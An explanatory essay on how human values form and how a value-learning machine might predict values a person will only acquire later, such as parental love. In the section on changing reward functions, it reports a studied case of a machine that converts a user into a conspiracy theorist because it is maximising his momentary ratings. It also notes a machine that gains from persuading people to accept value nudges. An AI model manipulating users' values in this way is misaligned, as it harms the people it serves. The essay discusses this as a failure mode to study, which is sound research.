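Theories of value formation try to explain how people come to care about things, and value learning is the attempt to have a machine find out what people value. Both depend on whether experience only redirects and reweights inherited feelings or also adds new ones. For example, a woman may be unable to tell how much she would care about a child of her own. A theory of value formation should explain where that care would come from, while researchers in value learning have the more practical problem of how a machine could predict it before it exists.

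### Inherited drives and a learning cortex

In *Valence & Normativity*, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues that everything people want traces back to innate drives, which are circuits that the genome builds, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Some make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and Byrnes thinks there are probably hundreds more, including drives behind compassion, revenge and the wish for admiration. People learn what to want as signals from these circuits train the cortex.

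On his model, the brain gives every thought a score. If the thought "I'm going to get up" scores above zero, the person probably gets up. If it scores below zero, another thought replaces it and she stays in bed. Byrnes calls this score "valence", but it measures a thought's pull, so it is closer to wanting than to felt goodness. He treats pleasure as a separate signal, which comes from the inherited circuits and is averaged with a guess that the brain has learned from experience:

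score = c × pleasure + (1 − c) × learned guess

The number c, between 0 and 1, measures how far the inherited circuits override the learned guess. It is high when a thirsty person feels water on her tongue and low when she does a sum in her head. Suppose someone is cold and thinks of fetching a jumper from upstairs. If the climb has a pleasure of −2, the learned guess is +6 and c is 0.25, the score is 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × 6 = 4. Because the score is positive, she goes, even though she doesn't enjoy the climb. Byrnes was less sure of this account of pleasure than of the rest of his theory, and thought there was about a 30 per cent chance that he would consider it importantly wrong within a year or two.

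Byrnes argues that inherited circuits can produce the pleasure people get from friendship and discovery because the circuits receive learned information. Other parts of the brain learn to predict bodily reactions such as disgust or arousal from whatever the person is thinking about, and the inherited circuits respond to those predictions. This is his reply to a common objection from readers, that no inherited circuit could detect friendship or discovery because the genome cannot specify what an email from a particular friend will look like. In April 2026 he added a clarification that the circuits receive learned information, because calling them "hardwired" had misled people.

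Compassion is his most detailed example. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) suggests that the brainstem detects other people by simple cues such as faces and voices. While someone is present, the brain learns what a person in pain is like. When nobody is there, this learning stops, but the brain still uses what it learned. Someone can therefore feel bad about the suffering of faceless aliens he will never meet, much as a child who has internalised a caregiver's approval still responds to it when the caregiver is absent.

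This theory can easily explain puberty. In a discussion of the psychologist Geoffrey Miller's essay *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes says that innate rewards change over a lifetime through development, not learning, and gives the rise in sex drive at puberty as an example. He could say the same of parenthood, in which case the genome would already have specified Maia's new drive.

A new kind of good feeling that did not depend at all on innate drives would refute the theory. But a convincing example would be hard to find, because under the theory inherited circuits can respond to almost anything a person has learned. Byrnes could even attribute the finch's reward for matching his tutor's song to an inherited circuit that compares the two songs. The theory can't explain everything, though, because Byrnes requires that the genome have some way of building each circuit, which he says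 rules out many attractive proposals.

### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a theory that puts more weight on learning. Their example is a baby who drinks juice. Its sweetness triggers an inherited reward, and the brain strengthens whatever it was doing just before, such as making the baby grab the pouch. Later the baby learns to move towards a pouch across the room, and then to keep track of where one might be. Pope and Turner call the result a "shard", a set of learned tendencies that become active in certain situations and favour certain plans. An adult has many shards, which compete to influence what she does.

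Pope and Turner argue that genes could not specify most values directly. The idea of death, for example, forms in different brain cells in different people, so the genome can't specify in advance which cells to link to fear. It can only provide crude rewards, from which experience builds the other values.

Miller objects that this comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate. Studies of twins find that genetic differences account for a good part of the differences between people in political, religious and moral values. A 2015 analysis of 17,804 human traits put the average share at 49 per cent. Shard theory's developers replied that they had never held a blank-slate view, would have guessed about 50 per cent, and were making a claim about how genes influence values, not how much. Byrnes adds that inherited rewards can shape opinions slowly. For example, a girl whose drives dispose her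 to like authoritarian ideas won't hold any until she comes across them, perhaps as an adult.

Twin studies don't help much with whether experience creates new feelings. They explain why people differ, but two people could hold opposite political views out of the same anger and pride. Miller's point that many inherited tendencies appear only at puberty or parenthood is more useful. He thinks shard theory, by contrast, gives genes little role after birth.

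Pope and Turner could accept that rewards change with age. If hormones made a baby's face more rewarding, new shards would form around it. This would fit Jeff Kaufman's experience, since his interest in other people's children grew over months. An attraction that appears before any reward is harder to explain with their theory. The salt-deficient rats ran to the lever before they had found the taste of brine pleasant, so nothing had yet strengthened their tendency to approach the lever. Maia's sudden interest in her baby may be similar.

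According to shard theory, people constantly acquire new values, but a shard is a tendency to think and act in certain ways, not a feeling. If a new kind of pleasure were discovered, Pope and Turner would have to give up only the claim that everything starts from inherited rewards.

### Values as a total of many valences

Byrnes and shard theory both start from rewards. Gordon Worley's *Values, Valence, and Alignment* starts from valence and proposes that the brain constructs values out of it. Worley rejects Carruthers's view that valence represents value, because that view explains something simple in terms of something more complicated. He thinks that what people call their values is the experience of adding up many valence signals.

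In simplified notation, his model of how good a situation x seems to someone is:

U(x) = A(v₁(x), v₂(x), …, vₙ(x))

Each v is one of the brain's control systems, such as the one that keeps the body warm, and gives the situation a positive or negative number. The function A combines these numbers into a single number, U. The person prefers whichever situation has the higher U, and a machine shares her values if it ranks situations in the same order.

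Worley acknowledges that the model describes a person at a single moment. It can represent puberty or parenthood only as a switch from one set of functions to another. It also doesn't specify where the functions come from, so a new kind of pleasure could be another function v. The model could not accommodate a pleasure that people were unable to weigh against their others, because A has to turn all the signals into one number. Worley presents the proposal as a bet that neuroscience will find that values are built this way.

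### Rewards as evidence about values

John Wentworth and David Lorell observe that people talk as if their values were facts they could discover, saying things like "I thought I wanted that job, but I was wrong". They suggest that the brain also treats values this way and uses reward as evidence about them.

In their example, a man tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys it, and concludes that he values it. Then he learns that he has been eating ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers his opinion of the dish. On reflection, he decides that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths. This aversion would have caused the disgust whether or not he valued the food, so the disgust is weaker evidence about his values, and he raises his opinion part of the way back. Statisticians call this "explaining away". Wet pavement is evidence of rain, but weaker evidence once you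 know that a sprinkler was on.

On this view, a new father may say either that he has discovered he always valued children or that his values have changed. Wentworth suggests treating a lasting change in someone's rewards as a change in values, but compares a brief disturbance to a fault on a television screen. Parental love usually lasts, so Wentworth would probably say that the father's values had changed.

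But if knowing that an aversion to insects is automatic makes a man's disgust at escamoles weaker evidence of his values, then knowing about oxytocin should make a mother's love weaker evidence of hers. Few mothers would accept that. Both feelings have a biological cause, so a biological cause can't be what makes a feeling misleading. The theory needs another way to decide which rewards to discount. One critic made a related point about someone who loves singing except when he is ill. The singer could say that illness hides how much he values singing, or that he values singing only when he is well, and no further evidence would show which is right. Wentworth accepts that some uncertainty about values may remain whatever the evidence.

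A new kind of pleasure would also be consistent with this theory. It would be a new kind of evidence, which the person would have to learn to interpret.

### What should a machine look for?

A machine that learns what people value usually starts with their choices. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) argues that choices alone are a poor guide to values. In one experiment, three-year-olds could point to a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and they received the tray they had not pointed to. They often pointed to the five even though they understood the rule. A machine that inferred their values from these choices would conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

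Choices also don't show why someone holds a value, which matters when circumstances change. American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A machine with data only on landowners' wish for unlimited height could not have predicted that most of them would lose little they cared about when the law changed.

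Sotala therefore defines values as concepts that the brain has associated with reward and that people come to value for their own sake. He concentrates on liking because he suspects that people care less about wants they don't enjoy satisfying, such as compulsions. His machine would first identify what rewards a person, including food, the avoidance of pain, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then work out how good or bad various ideas feel to her. If its estimates were uncertain for a future she had never experienced, it would predict how rewarding she would find living in it. Parenthood requires this last step, which depends on knowing what can reward her.

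### Two formulas for reward

If people inherit a fixed stock of good and bad feelings, a simple formula for the reward a person gets from an outcome x is:

R = w₁(s)f₁(x) + w₂(s)f₂(x) + … + wₙ(s)fₙ(x)

Each f measures how much of one inherited good, such as sweetness or company, the outcome provides. Each w is the weight of that good when the body is in state s. Hunger raises the weight of food, and a hormone might raise the weight of sex or of caring for a baby from zero. When a feeling gets a new object, the person has learned that another thing provides one of the same goods. In a mixture, several terms are large at once, though the sum leaves out the thoughts that help make it what it is.

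If experience can enlarge the stock, the formula needs extra terms:

R = w₁(s)f₁(x) + … + wₙ(s)fₙ(x) + g₁(x, h) + … + gₘ(x, h)

If experience can create new basic feelings, a person's history determines both what each feeling responds to and how many basic feelings the person has. Two people with identical bodies but different histories could then have different sets of basic feelings.

These formulas describe reward, and an extra term in them need not represent an extra feeling. The finch's learned song may give him a new source of reward without a new kind of pleasure. But a machine that predicts what someone will seek can get it wrong if it leaves out a source of reward, whatever that reward feels like.

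### A weight that present choices don't reveal

Suppose a childless woman, Nora, gives company a weight of 2 and rest a weight of 1. If she had a baby, she would give caring for it an unknown weight, k. The amounts in the table are invented.

| Evening | Company | Rest | Care of her own child | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with friends | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Quiet evening alone | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
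| Evening with her baby | 1 | −2 | 2 | 2k |

Nora can now choose only between the first two evenings. She goes to dinner because 6 is more than 4, and she would do so whether k were 0, 5 or 500. A machine could record her choices for twenty years and predict every one correctly without learning anything about k.

Now suppose the machine thinks k is equally likely to be 1 or 5. Bayes' rule tells it how to update this opinion:

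new odds = old odds × (probability of her choices if k = 5) ÷ (probability of her choices if k = 1)

Her choices are equally probable either way, so the machine's odds stay even. It calculates the expected value of an evening with her baby as 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, the same as dinner with friends. It can't predict which she would prefer as a mother.

As L. A. Paul argues, Nora may not know how much she would value her own child either. Her decision about whether to have one would then show what she expects k to be, which may differ from its actual value.

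The example assumes that nothing Nora does now is connected with k. But her pleasure in a friend's baby might be a clue, since people without children are already attracted to babies. The better that pleasure predicts parental love, the smaller the problem. Adult attraction, which develops with puberty, fits the assumption more closely, because choices made in childhood are little guide to it.

### Learning from people who are already parents

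The obvious solution is to watch parents. Suppose the machine finds 100 parents who weight company and rest as Nora does and have a babysitter for the evening, and 80 of them choose to stay with their baby. If k is always either 1 or 5, those 80 must have k = 5, because 2k is more than 6 only when k is 5. If Nora resembles these parents, the machine should expect an evening with her baby to be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, which is more than the 6 for dinner.

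But suppose 75 of the parents grew up with younger siblings, and 72 of those stayed at home, compared with eight of the other 25. Nora has no siblings. Based on the 25 parents like her, the chance that k is 5 is 0.32, so the evening is worth 0.32 × 10 + 0.68 × 2 = 4.56, and dinner is the better choice after all.

This reversal doesn't prove that growing up with siblings creates a new source of reward, since it could instead have changed the weight of an inherited one. In either case, the machine can use data from parents whose histories are like Nora's. The two views have different consequences when nobody has had a history like hers. If the stock is fixed, the machine is missing the weight Nora would give to a known source of reward, because the parents it has watched show which sources exist. If her life would give her a source of reward that no other parent has, watching more parents would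 not reveal it.

Even if the basic feelings are fixed at birth, people may differ a great deal in how strong each one is. Byrnes thinks almost everyone has the same innate drives but in different strengths, so some people feel the wish for admiration acutely and others only mildly. Data from other people would then give the machine a range of likely strengths for each of Nora's drives, but not the actual strength. The parents' choices are also evidence only of what they want, not of what they enjoy.

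### Modelling the drives themselves

A machine with an accurate model of the inherited drives could predict choices that neither Nora nor anyone like her had yet made. For example, a machine trained only on observations of Robinson and Berridge's rats would have wrongly predicted their response to the brine lever. If it also had a model of how salt shortage changes the value of salt, it could have predicted that the rats would run to the lever.

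Evolutionary theory could help identify the drives. Sotala describes simulations by Satinder Singh and colleagues in which artificial creatures could do nothing to improve their fitness in the first half of their lives. The creatures did best if they found certain simple actions rewarding while young, because they would later need to combine those actions into more complex ones. By similar reasoning, a machine could predict that people inherit some reward for looking after their children, even if it had only observed ten-year-olds.

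This approach needs a good list of human drives, which nobody has. Byrnes says he doesn't yet know how most social instincts work in the brain. Evolutionary reasoning is also little help in predicting how strong a drive will be in a particular person. And if experience can add sources of reward, even a perfect list of inherited drives would be incomplete, and the machine would also need a model of how the brain makes new ones. Researchers have a candidate mechanism for the finch's song, but no comparable model of how experience could give a person a new pleasure.

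### Which changes should count?

Even a machine that predicted Nora's future values perfectly would have to decide whether to serve her current values or those she might have if she became a mother. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a model in which a person's reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome, can change over time, including through the machine's own actions.

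In their main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates seeing the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. After three, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A machine that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each made at the time of the experience, will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected at the start.

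Most people think the machine has wronged Bob, but the same numbers could describe a man who dreads looking after a baby, has one, and then loves it. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story while keeping the mathematics can make the influence seem desirable, so the right answer may depend on something not included in the numbers.

They compare eight rules for deciding whose valuation counts, and find a serious fault in each.

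| Valuation the machine serves | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the machine for making her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every objection she had along the way |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in old values or make her later self miserable |
| The one she would have had at each moment without the machine | Gives up on helping her values improve |
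| The person's at each moment, but the machine must not affect how her values develop | May leave the machine almost nothing to do |
| The person's now, ignoring later effects | Limits what the machine can do, and can still favour clickbait |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every valuation she could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | May permit only inaction |

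A machine that kept serving the values it learned from a ten-year-old would work badly once she reached puberty, because it would treat her new interest in sex as irrelevant or even as something to prevent. Researchers call this "lock-in". The rule of serving a person's initial values can also harm the person it is meant to protect. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it once he becomes one. A machine that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy.

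The rule that the machine should serve the values Nora would have had without it works much better for puberty, since puberty happens anyway. It helps less with parenthood, because whether Nora has a child may depend on the machine's advice, and the rule would tie that advice to the person she would have become without any advice.

The last rule in the table seems the safest. The machine may act only if, for every reward function θ that the person could come to have,

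expected reward under θ if the machine acts ≥ expected reward under θ if it does nothing

This rule forbids showing Bob conspiracy theories, because his original self objects. It might still allow a machine to arrange for Nora to spend a weekend with a friend's children, if both the childless Nora and the mother she could become would be glad of it. But the rule requires a complete list of the reward functions she could acquire. That list would be hard to write even if the stock of reward terms is fixed, and if experience can add new terms, nobody may be able to write it in advance.

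Knowing where a feeling came from also would not settle whether a change in someone's values is legitimate. A drug addiction can take over someone's life through rewards that she inherited, and most people would object to it. Most would welcome the pleasure that a listener might gain from years of studying music, even though nobody inherited that pleasure.

### Letting people choose how they change

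People already try to control how their desires change. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become someone who wants cigarettes. He also imagines a man who has spent years trying to prevent nuclear war and refuses a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. But people accept many other changes and later describe themselves as older and wiser. Byrnes mentions the cynical explanation that they have no choice and approve of whatever they have become.

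A machine could therefore ask which kinds of change someone approves of. Sotala suggests that it check, before acting, whether the person would approve of the action under their existing values, so that it doesn't rewrite people's minds to make them easier to satisfy. He also thinks a machine might nudge people towards values that are easier to fulfil, if they agreed. This is risky in light of Carroll and colleagues' results, because a machine that gains from such nudges also gains from persuading people to agree to them.

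*Ah Motiva 2*, a November 2025 essay on values and novelty, argues that people can value a way of changing, which it calls a "process value". For example, someone who wants her country to have a parliament may have no view on next year's budget but want parliament to decide it, along with questions nobody has thought of yet. A process value can't be written down beforehand as a ranking of outcomes, because the ranking doesn't exist until the process produces it. A process value also has to keep up with new things, because a parliament that couldn't understand a powerful new technology would lose control to whoever could.

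The essay also describes how people make new values by reinterpreting what they already have. For example, a woman might decide that God gave her a voice so that she could sing, and singing would then matter to her in a way it didn't before. In the terms used here, she has a new purpose, but the joy she takes in it may be a feeling she already had.

Nora could have a process value about parenthood. She might want to hear from many parents, including unhappy ones, spend time with children, and decide without anyone pressuring her. A machine could help her do this without knowing k. It also wouldn't need to know whether her love for a child would be an inherited feeling or one created by her experience.

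But such a process may not lead to a single answer. Byrnes argues that reflecting on one's values is unlike deriving theorems from axioms, because once someone comes to like a new way of thinking, it changes how she judges everything afterwards. The order in which she considers things can therefore affect her conclusions. If Nora visits a friend with a cheerful toddler before she talks to an exhausted father, she may decide differently than if she meets them in the reverse order. A machine that arranges the visits has to choose an order, so it may influence her decision even if it has promised not to.
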